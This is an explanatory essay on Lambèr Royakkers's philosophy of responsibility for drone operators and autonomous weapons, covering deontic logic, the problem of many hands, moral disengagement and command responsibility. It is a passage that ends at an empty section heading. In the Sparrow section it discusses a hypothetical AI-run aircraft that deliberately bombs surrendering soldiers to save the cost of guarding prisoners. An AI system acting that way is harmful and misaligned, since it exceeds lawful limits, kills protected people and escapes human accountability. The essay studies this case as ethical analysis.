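# Lambèr Royakkers on military robots, autonomous weapons and moral responsibility

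## Royakkers's career and his account of responsibility

Lambèr Royakkers is a Dutch ethicist of technology and professor of Ethics of the Digital Society at Eindhoven University of Technology. Much of his work concerns armed military robots, both drones that a pilot steers from another continent and weapons that pick out targets without a human approving each one. He asks who is morally responsible when such a machine kills someone it should not have. With different co-authors, he has argued that it may be unfair to blame the remote operator of an armed robot, and that commanders can usually be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Both arguments draw on a general account of responsibility, part of which Royakkers worked out in formal logic.

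According to Eindhoven University of Technology, Royakkers studied technical mathematics, philosophy and social sciences there, and then law at Tilburg University. He received his doctorate from Tilburg in 1996 for work on the logic of legal norms. From 2007 he was also associate professor of military ethics at the Netherlands Defence Academy in Breda, which trains Dutch officers. Eindhoven's profile of him gives both 2012 and 2014 as the end of that post. He has long been connected with the Rathenau Institute in The Hague, which studies the social effects of new technology for the Dutch parliament and public, and has written on robots and digitalisation with its researcher Rinie van Est. Most of his work is co-authored, so the views attributed to him are usually shared with van Est, the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn or the philosopher Ibo van de Poel.

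### The logic of legal rules

Royakkers wrote his doctorate on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The law of war, for example, requires whoever plans an attack to do what is feasible to check that the target is military. If *v* stands for "the attacker checks the target", this rule becomes O(*v*), "it is obligatory that *v*". Permission is defined in terms of obligation, so *v* is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory, or P(*v*) = ¬O(¬*v*). On the usual reading, O(*v*) is true when *v* holds in every possible world where everybody keeps the rules. It can therefore be true even when *v* is false in the actual world. A logic of law needs this feature because an attacker who skips the check was still obliged to make it.

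For legal purposes O(*v*) is still too thin, because the formula does not show whose duty it is. Royakkers wrote a master's thesis at Eindhoven on predicate deontic logic, which adds variables for persons, so that the rule can read

∀x (Attacker(x) → O(Checks(x)))

or "for every x, if x is an attacker, then x ought to check the target". His doctoral work and a book of 1998 went further in fitting deontic logic to real legal rules. With other logicians he later added the structure of organisations: who has power over whom, who passes tasks to whom, who informs whom. That last step leads directly to the subject of responsibility. Once a formula can express that one officer handed a task to another, it can also express that the task fell between them.

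### Freedom, knowledge and the loop

In his writing on robots, Royakkers makes responsibility depend on a few conditions. *The cubicle warrior* (Royakkers and van Est 2010) starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who tie responsibility to control over one's behaviour and its consequences. The paper divides control into two requirements. The voluntariness condition is that the person acted freely. If someone forced her to act, it is unreasonable to hold her responsible for the act or its consequences. The knowledge condition is that she knew the relevant facts and consequences, or should have known them, so ignorance is not always an excuse. A pilot who never opened the briefing that marked a building as a hospital did not know what he was bombing, but he has no excuse, because others could reasonably expect him to read it.

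The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives these two conditions, control and knowledge, as the ones philosophers usually recognise, and Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands* traces the idea back to Aristotle. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) admit in a note in *Lethal Military Robots* that the list is incomplete, because a person must also have had some causal part in the outcome. They set that condition aside to concentrate on control. They also allow that an organisation, as well as a person, can be a moral agent.

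How much control a human keeps over a weapon depends on their place in what military writers call the loop. A person *in the loop* approves each attack before the weapon fires. A person *on the loop* watches the machine and steps in if something goes wrong. A person *out of the loop* plays no part once the weapon is launched. These labels apply to functions more than to whole machines. For example, SWORDS, an armed ground robot that the US military brought to Iraq in 2007, could drive itself towards a target by satellite navigation. But a human had to fire its guns, so there was a human in the loop for the decision to kill.

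The two conditions apply differently to each position. Someone in the loop makes the lethal decision, so the main question is what she knew when she made it. Someone on the loop may be at fault for failing to intervene, which depends largely on whether there was time to notice the error and stop it. When humans are out of the loop, their last free decisions are planning the operation, setting the weapon's limits and launching it. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think those decisions are normally enough to make a commander responsible. Royakkers and van Est already expected in 2010 that operators would drift from controlling robots to merely monitoring them, or from in the loop to on the loop, though they did not use those terms.

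### Five senses of one word

So far "responsible" has meant roughly "open to blame". The word has other uses, and *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the 2015 book by van de Poel, Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, distinguishes five. Van de Poel wrote the chapter that sets them out, so the scheme is mainly his. Royakkers co-wrote the introduction and, with the computer scientist Tiago de Lima, the chapter that expresses the scheme in formal logic.

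Two senses are forward-looking. Responsibility as *obligation* means that an agent ought to see to it that something is the case, as when an officer has the task of keeping the list of protected buildings up to date. Responsibility as *virtue* describes a person who takes on such tasks of her own accord and uses judgement when they conflict. The other three senses concern something that has already happened. Responsibility as *accountability* means that the officer owes an explanation if a missile hits one of the protected buildings. Responsibility as *blameworthiness* applies if that explanation is inadequate and blame is fitting. Responsibility as *liability* is the duty to put things right, for instance by paying the victims.

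Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A state can owe compensation for a strike for which nobody deserves blame, and an officer can be called to account and clear herself. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* applies the book to Volkswagen, whose chief executive Martin Winterkorn resigned in 2015 over the company's cheating in emissions tests. He accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing, which is a contradiction only if "responsibility" has a single sense.

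The senses of responsibility also have different conditions. In the book, blame has five: the agent had the capacity to act responsibly, contributed causally, did something wrong, was free to act, and knew or could have known what might happen. The robot papers use only two of these, freedom and knowledge. A capable agent, a causal link and a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing are enough for accountability, and the agent must then show that she is not to blame.

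In their textbook *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering* (2011), van de Poel and Royakkers had already divided responsibility into two kinds. Passive responsibility applies after something has gone wrong and covers accountability, blame and liability. Active responsibility is the duty to look out for harm and prevent it beforehand. The opening case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers at a contractor had warned against launching in the cold. The engineers' warning is an example of active responsibility, while the question of who had to answer for overriding it concerns passive responsibility.

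### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase "the problem of many hands" in 1980 for the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many officials have each contributed a little to a policy. In the 2015 book's narrower definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any of the individuals in it. This is one form of responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for a responsible person but no one can fairly be held responsible.

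Under this definition, an unsolved case is not a problem of many hands. If one member of a team leaked a secret and nobody knows which, someone is still to blame, and a good enough investigation would find that person. The philosopher van Hees addresses this situation in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, where he assumes that the responsible individuals exist and looks for procedures that would identify them at reasonable cost. In a true problem of many hands, investigators could know everything that happened and still find nobody to blame, so the remedy has to be a different division of tasks before the next case. Many writers blur the two. Oxford University Press refers to cases where it is "difficult or impossible" to assign responsibility to individuals, and even the publisher's description of the 2015 book uses similar wording.

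Besides organisations such as armies and firms, the book counts as collectives people who act jointly without a formal organisation. It also includes "occasional collections", which are people with no common aim who could still reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. Climate change is one of its examples.

Royakkers and van Est give two reasons why a responsibility gap matters in the military case, even if no individual did anything blameworthy. First, victims, the public and often soldiers find it morally unsatisfactory that civilians die and nobody is held responsible. Second, people who hold nobody responsible may learn nothing from the mistake. The second reason seems stronger because, as the two authors concede, the wish for someone to blame can be misplaced.

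### An illustration: three officers and a truck

In an invented case, a strike on a truck goes ahead only if three staff officers all confirm it. Ann follows phone signals and knows that the target is truck number 12. Bram studies aerial pictures and knows that number 12 loaded at a certain warehouse that morning. Carla deals with relief agencies and knows that every truck leaving that warehouse that morning carries food and a civilian driver. Together the three facts show that the target is civilian, but no two of them are enough. Bram and Carla could work out between them that number 12 carries food, but not that anyone means to attack it. No rule or channel connects the three officers, and none has any reason to suspect what the others know. All three confirm the strike, and the driver is killed.

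Ann, Bram and Carla each meet the voluntariness condition, because nobody threatened them and any one of them could have stopped the strike by refusing. The team as a whole was under no outside compulsion either.

No member of the team meets the knowledge condition. Ann, Bram and Carla did not know that the truck was civilian, and as the case is set up, none of them could reasonably have found out. But the team had all the facts, and a two-minute call would have brought those facts together. It is reasonable to expect a military staff to make that call before killing someone. The team therefore meets both conditions, although no member does. In a passage that Quartz quotes, Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart describe the general pattern, in which a group could foresee a harm that no individual could.

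The gap concerns blame. All three officers may still have to account for what they did, and the state may still owe the driver's family compensation.

De Lima and Royakkers express such cases in an extended version of coalition epistemic dynamic logic, a logic of what agents know and what their joint actions bring about. In simplified notation, let [confirm]*k* mean "if all three confirm, a civilian is killed". Write K with a person's name for what that person knows, and D for what follows from everything the members know between them. The case is then

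¬K_Ann [confirm]*k* ∧ ¬K_Bram [confirm]*k* ∧ ¬K_Carla [confirm]*k* ∧ D_team [confirm]*k*

Behind the symbols is a simple picture. Each officer has a set of situations that she cannot rule out, and she knows something if it holds in all of them. Ann's set includes situations where truck 12 carries rockets, so she does not know that confirming will kill a civilian. For the team one keeps only the situations that no member can rule out, and in every one of those the truck carries food. Blame requires knowledge together with the other conditions. The formula for blame therefore comes out false for each officer and true for the team, which is the definition of the problem of many hands in symbols:

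Blame_team(*k*) ∧ ¬Blame_Ann(*k*) ∧ ¬Blame_Bram(*k*) ∧ ¬Blame_Carla(*k*)

The logic makes the assumptions visible, and two are questionable. The first is that the team knows something when the relevant facts are divided among its three members. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, defend the idea that a group can know what none of its members knows, but only if the group handles information properly, and this team plainly does not. It is safer to claim that the team *should* have known. But if the team should have pooled its facts, presumably someone should have arranged for it to do so, most likely whoever designed a procedure with three confirmations and no exchange of information between them. If that person could have foreseen the danger, someone is to blame after all. Whether there is a gap of this kind therefore depends on how many people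 one considers, and also on small details. If a standing order required Carla to circulate her list of relief trucks and she forgot, she would meet the knowledge condition.

The second weakness is causation. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) believe that the formal work in the 2015 book also needs a model of cause and effect. A change to the example shows why one might agree. If two confirmations are enough and all three officers confirm, no single refusal would have saved the driver. A test based only on what each officer could have prevented then clears all three for a bad reason.

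### Are there fewer gaps than it seems?

The most direct challenge comes from Braham and van Hees (2009), two philosophers who also use formal methods. They say in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that claims about responsibility gaps are too hasty and result from a lack of formal analysis. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They count conduct as a cause when it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. This covers the case where two confirmations are enough, since Ann's and Bram's together suffice and neither would alone.

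Their third condition, which Braham and Van Hees (2012) call the avoidance potential, closes many gaps. It does not ask whether the person could have prevented the harm. It asks whether she could have made it less likely that she herself would contribute. Duijf (2023), in *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility*, writes their theory as a formula:

[i caus]φ ∧ ¬[i prom]¬[i caus]φ

In words, agent i contributed to φ and did not choose the action most likely to keep her from contributing. When herders ruin a common pasture, for example, each could have kept some cattle at home, and each is responsible if that was a reasonable thing to ask. This holds even though no single herder could have saved the pasture, which makes it look like a textbook case of many hands.

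This theory does not directly apply to the truck case. If it did, all three officers would be responsible, because each contributed and each could have refused. But Braham and van Hees assume, as a first step to be relaxed later, that everyone knows which outcome follows from which combination of actions and is uncertain only about what the others will do. Ann, Bram and Carla don't know which outcomes follow from their combined actions. The objection therefore has force against gaps that come from the number of contributors, but much less against gaps that come from scattered information, which are the ones to worry about in a military staff where analysts see different screens.

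Braham and van Hees also accept that gaps can occur. In a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, they give the example of two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place, guess differently and miss each other. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the failure. They also prove that a decision procedure without a dictator can rule out all such gaps only if it allows members to be responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, if a committee appoints a man who works on social choice theory, a member who voted for a woman in the same field can share responsibility for the choice of field but not for the choice of a man. In *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, Duijf (2018) finds no gaps among people who are justified in reasoning purely as individuals in a competitive setting. That result does not apply to a targeting team, whose members are supposed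 to cooperate.

In the 2015 book, Neelke Doorn proposes that the people involved in a project decide together how to divide responsibilities. She draws on John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks endorse the same arrangement for their own reasons. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this will work. A consequentialist, who judges by results, and a deontologist, who judges by duties and rights, disagree about what makes a division fair, so there is little reason to expect them to agree on a particular one. They may share no common ground, or what they share may not settle the question at hand.

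One reply is that people often agree more easily on a task than on its justification. A consequentialist can accept that Carla should circulate her list because doing so saves lives and takes almost no effort, and a deontologist can accept it because drivers have a right not to be killed through carelessness. In armed forces, the chain of command and humanitarian law also settle many duties in advance. The reply is weaker when the burden is heavy and the candidates are very different, such as a software company that could cheaply add a warning and a commander who accepted the risk of doing without one. In such cases, followers of different theories may well choose different candidates, and the reviewer's doubt stands. That doubt does not affect the definition of the problem of many hands, since people can recognise that nobody was responsible for checking the truck without agreeing on who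 should check it next time.

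## Whether a drone operator can be held responsible

Many writers on military robots want a human to approve each attack, partly so that someone can answer for a mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow held in 2007 that assigning responsibility is no problem as long as a human operator approves every use of lethal force. In *The cubicle warrior*, Royakkers and van Est dispute this for remote operators, such as a pilot at a base in Nevada who fires missiles from a Predator drone over Afghanistan. They agree that in general one can hold such operators responsible for their decisions, but they think the job changes operators in a way that makes it unreasonable to do so.

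### The argument of 2010

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is reasonable to hold someone responsible for a decision only if she meets the voluntariness and knowledge conditions.
2. Distance, safety and a screen like that of a computer game lead remote operators to dehumanise the enemy.
3. Dehumanisation causes moral disengagement.
4. A morally disengaged operator is not fully aware of the consequences of her decisions.
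5. She therefore fails the knowledge condition, and it is not reasonable to hold her responsible.

For premise 2, Royakkers and van Est point out that operators feel no fear, because nobody can shoot back at them, and that the military recruits and trains soldiers with computer games. They also quote a young drone pilot who compared the work to a video game. Premise 3 comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who uses the term *moral disengagement* for the mental processes that switch off the guilt that would normally restrain a harmful act. Dehumanising the victim is one of them. In a 2017 article in The Psychologist, Bandura lists others: shifting responsibility to someone else, spreading it so widely that nobody seems to bear it, playing down the harm, and blaming the victim.

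If the argument is sound, having a human in the loop does little to settle who is responsible, because the person who made the lethal decision would not meet the conditions for blame.

The weak step is from premise 4 to the conclusion. The knowledge condition concerns what the operator knew or should have known, but premise 4 requires full awareness, which is much more demanding. A pilot who thinks of the people on her screen as vermin still knows that they will die when she fires. She lacks concern for them, but that is not normally an excuse. Royakkers and van Est do describe a state of mind that would rule out this knowledge, in which operators subconsciously believe that they are playing a video game. But they introduce it with an "if", and their conclusion omits that condition.

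The argument also seems to excuse too many people. Early in the paper, the two authors cite a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and marines in Iraq, who were on the ground rather than behind screens. Fewer than half said that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. If dehumanising others were enough to stop someone from meeting the knowledge condition, the soldiers with the most contempt for civilians would have the best excuse.

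A defender could reply that responsibility requires more than true beliefs about who will die, because someone who cannot see why a death matters cannot use those beliefs in deciding what to do. That seems right if the operator *cannot* see why a death matters, but whether this is true of remote operators is an empirical question.

### Abstract images, moral software and speed

Royakkers and van Est expect three developments to make matters worse by turning operators from controllers into monitors. They connect this with *locus of control*, a psychological term for how far people believe they can control outcomes. In the research they cite, people who believe they have little control are more likely to go along with harmful decisions. But responsibility depends on actual control, and an operator who feels powerless may still be able to refuse.

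Because real pictures of killing cause stress, some people have proposed showing drone operators abstract images instead. Royakkers and van Est imagine an extreme case, in which an operator thinks he is destroying avatars in a computer game but is actually killing real people on the other side of the globe.

This man fails the knowledge condition if he had no reason to suspect the trick. But whoever built the game and gave him the controls knew what was happening, so there is no responsibility gap. His excuse is his false belief, not moral disengagement, since he would be just as innocent if he felt sorry for every avatar. So the case lends little support to the claim about ordinary operators, who know that the people on the screen are real.

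Milder abstraction is a more realistic threat, since a symbol can leave out the one detail that identifies a civilian. Joseph Chapa describes a near miss in Afghanistan in E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*. Analysts watching video from a surveillance plane reported two people planting a bomb in a culvert. The plane's crew had doubts and delayed the strike several times. When the pair walked up to two adults, their size showed that they were children. They had been pulling out sticks to let the water through. If adults and children had appeared as the same symbol, the crew could not have seen the difference. The crew were on board the plane, but at 15,000 feet they also depended on a camera. An operator who gets only symbols and cannot ask for the video has a real excuse.

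Software may also steer an operator's moral choices. With US Army funding, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has worked on an *ethical governor*, a program that expresses the laws of war as formal prohibitions and obligations and checks a robot's use of force against them. For a remote operator, such a program might identify the people in the camera images as non-combatants and advise her not to fire. Later versions might block her order. Royakkers and van Est fear that her decision would then come from the machine rather than from moral reflection, and so would no longer be completely free. They also share the worry of the engineer Mary Cummings, who wrote in 2006 that such software can become a "moral buffer" between people and their actions by allowing operators to tell themselves that the machine made the decision.

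How far the buffer excuses anyone depends on what the governor did. If it gives a warning and the operator fires anyway, she is easier to blame than she would have been without it. If it blocks an unlawful shot, there is no killing to answer for. The case is harder when it gives no warning. Suppose the governor fails to recognise a wedding party, and an operator who has seen it catch many mistakes takes the lack of a warning as approval and fires. She still fired freely, because the governor can block a shot but cannot make her take one. Her excuse, if she has one, is that she did not know, and its strength depends on what her superiors told her about the governor and what she could see for herself.

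The last development is that robots can combine data from many sources faster than any human, and may present the operator with a single picture on which she must act at once. She cannot tell which sources went into it, how reliable they were or what the software left out. Royakkers and van Est mention the USS *Vincennes* as an early sign that automated systems can push people into deciding before they are ready. In July 1988 this American cruiser, which had a highly automated combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an attacking fighter and had only minutes to decide.

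The *Vincennes* case is good evidence about the effects of haste, but poor evidence about the effects of a tidy picture on a screen. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They were also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and, unlike a drone operator in Nevada, feared for their own lives. Still, of the three, speed gives an operator the best excuse. If she can neither check the picture nor wait, her ignorance is not her fault, however much or little she cares about the people in it. The blame may then lie with whoever put her in that position.

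### What operators report

The psychological studies cited in the 2010 paper did not examine drone operators. McAlister linked moral disengagement to support for military attacks on Iraq and Yugoslavia, Aquino and colleagues linked it to choosing death over non-lethal options for the perpetrators of the September 11 attacks, and Detert and colleagues linked it to unethical decisions more generally. These findings reasonably support the idea that disengaged people make harsher choices, but they do not show that a screen makes people disengaged. The paper also contains some evidence against that. It quotes an operator who spends twelve hours directing attacks and is at the dinner table with his children twenty minutes after leaving work. It reports fatigue and family tension among Predator crews, who would not need help with such stress if they thought they were playing a game.

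The most detailed later evidence is in Rauch and Ansari's *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, which draws on the private diaries of 43 people in the US Air Force's drone programme, interviews with the diarists, a visit to a base and almost 3,000 documents. Many operators came to know the people they watched rather than seeing them as blips. One wrote of having "attended" a son's wedding and, after a strike, the burials of several relatives. All the diarists questioned the meaning of their work to some degree. Rauch and Ansari report that the diarists saw themselves as morally culpable for life-and-death decisions and did not blame the technology, and that none denied responsibility to feel better.

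That last finding seems to conflict with some of the diaries. Twenty people coped by relying on military values, and one of them decided after months of struggle that it was not his job to question authority. This looks very much like what Bandura calls displacing responsibility. Another 17 gave the work a new meaning, such as making the world safer, and seven treated it as just a job. The counts add up to 44, perhaps because people changed strategy over time. Fourteen people eventually left.

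So the operators did disengage, but this seems to have happened later than in the 2010 argument. Royakkers and van Est argued that the screen prevents operators from grasping what they do. In the diaries, operators grasp it, suffer, and then look for a way to stop thinking about it. This matters a great deal for responsibility, because an operator who turns away from what she has understood knew what she was doing. The diarists may be more reflective than operators in general, though, since they keep a diary and were willing to show it to researchers. Rauch and Ansari found them through referrals from other diarists.

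Royakkers and van Est also describe an incident that fits both accounts. In February 2010 a drone crew followed three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for hours before missiles hit the vehicles and killed 23 civilians. Before the strike, the sensor operator, who controls the camera, remarked "more dudes, more chances". After the crew saw what looked like women and children, the operator was no longer comfortable with shooting. The remark shows the callousness that worries Royakkers and van Est, but new facts on the screen ended it, so this operator could still see what was at stake.

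Other interviews suggest that operators can use that ability before a strike. In a 2015 study reported by E-International Relations, Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, interviewed more than a hundred drone crew members. Twenty-two said they had stopped or delayed a strike because something seemed wrong, and all 22 believed that obeying without delay would almost certainly have harmed civilians or their property. Chapa heard similar stories in his own 31 interviews in 2019, which he did not intend as systematic data. The word "marionette" in the subtitle of the 2010 paper hardly fits these crew members. But people remember the strikes they stopped, and such interviews cannot show how often a crew noticed nothing and fired.

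Research on mental health supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Moral injury* is the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's own values. It requires a person to still be aware of those values, so Enemark (2019), in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, thinks some operators may be highly engaged morally. Rates of illness are harder to interpret. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) cites a study in which 4.3 per cent of participating Air Force drone operators reported moderate to severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, a lower rate than among troops returning from deployment. This could be a sign of disengagement, or only of not being shot at. The Hospitalist mentions another study in which 45.7 per cent had at least one psychological symptom. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders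 a new study covering moral injury as well as post-traumatic stress.

Drone operators in the war in Ukraine work through screens or goggles but close to the fighting. For *UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life*, Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) interviewed, between March and June 2026, 39 former operators, 32 of whom had flown strike missions. The interviews did not support their initial hypothesis that a screen makes combat feel like a game, for which they cite Royakkers and van Est as one source. Most of the veterans said that combat felt entirely real, and some attributed this to hearing the screams of the wounded on the radio channel they shared with the infantry.

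Yet some of the same veterans had become numb. One recorded each hit as "just another tick in a report", and another said that killing had become boring. A former infantryman found it easier to kill with a drone than with a rifle, which supports the claim about distance. But these men were themselves in danger, a few kilometres from the front, so safety in a cubicle cannot explain their detachment. Repetition and the need to stay sane seem better explanations. Skorokhod and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not generalise. They studied volunteers defending their own country, and crews who commute to a base in Nevada may well differ. Nine leading Ukrainian pilots told Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) that they sleep well because they see their hits as necessary defence. They may be right about that, so their clear conscience does not prove much.

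A drone operator can be morally engaged and disengaged at the same time. Peter Lee, who has interviewed British drone crews, objected in *Drone crews and moral engagement* (2017) that Bandura had in mind a narrow and illegitimate American use of drones, while crews from other countries fly in recognised conflicts under humanitarian law. Bandura answered in The Psychologist that soldiers can be morally engaged in their mission and disengaged from the killing it requires. Most of the evidence above fits this description. On that description, premise 2 of the 2010 argument is true of some operators some of the time, which is too little to support a general conclusion about what they can reasonably be blamed for.

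### Whether disengagement is itself a fault

An operator who has become too detached to take in what her missiles do may still be to blame if the detachment is her own fault, just as a drunk driver is to blame for not seeing a cyclist. The knowledge condition includes "should have known" to cover such cases.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) uses similar reasoning about autonomous weapons in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*. Those who launch one cannot predict exactly what it will do, but they know that it may behave unpredictably. Since imposing such a risk on others can be reckless, he thinks that talk of a responsibility gap excuses them too easily. By the same reasoning, a remote operator who notices that she has stopped caring, and carries on without telling anyone, would be taking a risk with other people's lives. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the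 Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, similarly argue that calling civilian deaths in actual strikes "honest errors" unjustifiably excuses the people involved.

How much the operator is still to blame depends on whether she could have done anything about her state of mind. Royakkers and van Est say that she is conditioned by a system of screens, training and procedures, none of which she chose. The diaries support them in one respect, since operators who asked their superiors for help received none and were told to "man up". An operator who reported the problem and was ordered to continue has done most of what one can fairly ask, short of refusing to fly, and the officers who ignored her are more at fault. An operator who enjoyed the numbness and kept quiet does not have this defence. Either operator may still have to account for a wrongful strike.

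### One interface for two purposes

Royakkers and van Est want designers to restore the remote operator's control with a computer system that conveys the moral reality of her decisions while reducing the strong emotions that contribute to war crimes. They give no design and call the task a real challenge.

The two aims fit together well in the case of fear and panic. One pilot told Chapa about a controller on the ground who was under fire and so disoriented that he sent the drone crew his own side's coordinates as the target. The crew were far from the danger and so not afraid, and their camera showed them what was happening on the ground. They noticed that something was wrong, compared the positions and corrected him.

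Guilt and grief are different, because they are a large part of how people register that a death matters. Hearing people they knew being hurt kept the Ukrainian operators in touch with reality, and no designer could make that sound less upsetting without also making it less real. An interface can still give operators some of the facts without the horror of seeing a body up close. Before a strike, it could show who has entered a building, how old each piece of information is and which analyst disagrees. Much of the remaining distress would then call for shorter shifts, counselling and officers who listen, rather than changes to the interface.

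Designing what the crew sees after a strike is harder. Crews often have to keep watching while survivors carry away the dead, and it would be kinder to them to switch the picture off or have someone else watch. But an operator needs to know before she fires again if the people she took for fighters were a family, and she may not find out if she never sees the result.

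## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so nobody decides to fire at the particular people it kills. If it kills the wrong people, it is harder to say who is responsible than when a remote operator has decided to fire at the people on her screen.

Not every civilian death in war is wrongful. The law of war judges attacks mainly by two principles. *Discrimination*, which lawyers usually call distinction, forbids attacking civilians on purpose. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. Royakkers and Olsthoorn describe the first principle as based on rights and the second as based on consequences. Both depend on what the attacker intended or expected, so an attacker whose shell lands in the wrong place and kills a family may have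 violated neither. Both also assume an attacker whose intentions and expectations a court could examine.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. In the story this is no malfunction. The machine has full information and a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that in this case there is nobody to try:

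1. It is possible to fight a war justly only if one can fairly hold someone responsible for the people killed in it.
2. It is unfair to hold the designers of an autonomous weapon responsible for its choices, because they could neither predict nor control them.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, for the same reason.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
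5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow supports premise 1 by saying that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The premise allows for exceptions, since accidents happen in every war. Sparrow objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

On premise 2, Sparrow agrees that negligent designers are to blame. But he thinks responsibility passes to the buyer if the designers warned that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target. And if the weapon learns, its behaviour may come to depend more on its experience than on its program. Blaming the designers would then be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

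The commander seems a better candidate, since armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that go astray. Sparrow accepts this answer for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets. Punishing the machine itself would require making it suffer in a way that people could pity. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

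Sparrow's argument depends on a middle category of machines, which he compares to child soldiers, that are autonomous enough to relieve the commander of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear it themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that commanders remain responsible for what child soldiers do. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, and so are his adult lieutenants. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, as when an instructor sends a learner driver out alone.

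This is a good reply for robots that a commander knows to be unreliable. It is less convincing for a robot that has passed every test, because arming a child is never reasonable, while deploying that robot might be.

### The commander who launches it

In *Military Robots and the Question of Responsibility* (2014), Royakkers and Olsthoorn argued that commanders are normally responsible, and that robots do not change this. That paper left out learning robots, which change their own behaviour through experience. The 2018 chapter includes them, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn think the commander is normally responsible even then, because the commander decided to deploy the weapon.

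They also doubt that a machine can choose in Sparrow's sense. They draw on Noorman and Johnson, who observe in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014) that people apply "autonomy" to robots as a metaphor and then treat what lies behind it as a black box. The questions about responsibility change once one looks at how designers understand and build this autonomy. A learning robot may find solutions that its makers did not think of, but its original programming still limits what it can do. Designers choose those limits, and a commander can find out what they are.

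The chapter holds the commander responsible under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders answer for crimes by their forces that they should have prevented. The doctrine does not fit robots well, because it concerns crimes by subordinates and a machine cannot commit a crime. But Royakkers and Olsthoorn hardly need it, because launching the weapon is the commander's own act and she can answer for it directly, as she would for ordering an artillery barrage.

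It is harder to decide how much a commander must know. The chapter cites the lawyer Charles Dunlap, who expects commanders to have a reasonable understanding of the foreseeable consequences and would not hold them responsible for unforeseeable ones. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles along a road, and it destroys a school bus. If it had confused the two in tests and she knew this, she is to blame. If she didn't know because she never asked for the test results, she should have asked. It is less clear whether she is to blame if the weapon made no such mistake in tests, and makes it now because it learned last week that the enemy had started painting its vehicles yellow.

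She could not have foreseen that particular mistake, but she knew that the weapon goes on learning and that learning can go wrong, so she could foresee a mistake of some kind. Whether she is to blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable to take.

### Accepting blame in advance

Royakkers and Olsthoorn adopt a 2015 proposal by the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens to settle who is responsible for consequences that nobody could foresee. Before anyone deploys the robot, an officer of high enough rank accepts responsibility for whatever it does. She gives up part of her freedom in exchange for the prestige of her position. If no officer is willing to accept this responsibility, the army should not use the robot.

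This partly answers Sparrow. It is not obviously unfair to hold someone to a promise she made freely, though an officer who expects that refusing would end her career is not entirely free. Sparrow also writes that respect for the enemy requires someone to "accept responsibility" for the decision to kill, or be capable of bearing it, and an officer who signs accepts it.

But a promise can create only some kinds of responsibility. The officer can take on the duty to supervise the weapon, explain what happened and see that victims receive compensation, much as a guarantor takes on another person's debt. She cannot make herself blameworthy by promising. A father who promises to take the blame for anything his son does this year is not guilty of the burglary his son commits in June. If the weapon makes a mistake that no careful officer could have foreseen, punishing her gives the public a culprit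 who did nothing wrong. If she signed without asking how the weapon had performed in tests, she is to blame for recklessness, but she would be even if she had not promised to accept responsibility.

The blank check is more useful before the weapon is deployed. An officer who knows she will have to answer personally is likely to insist on better tests and a smaller area of operations. If everyone who knows the weapon well refuses to sign, that is strong evidence that it is not ready.

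### Designers and the South African gun

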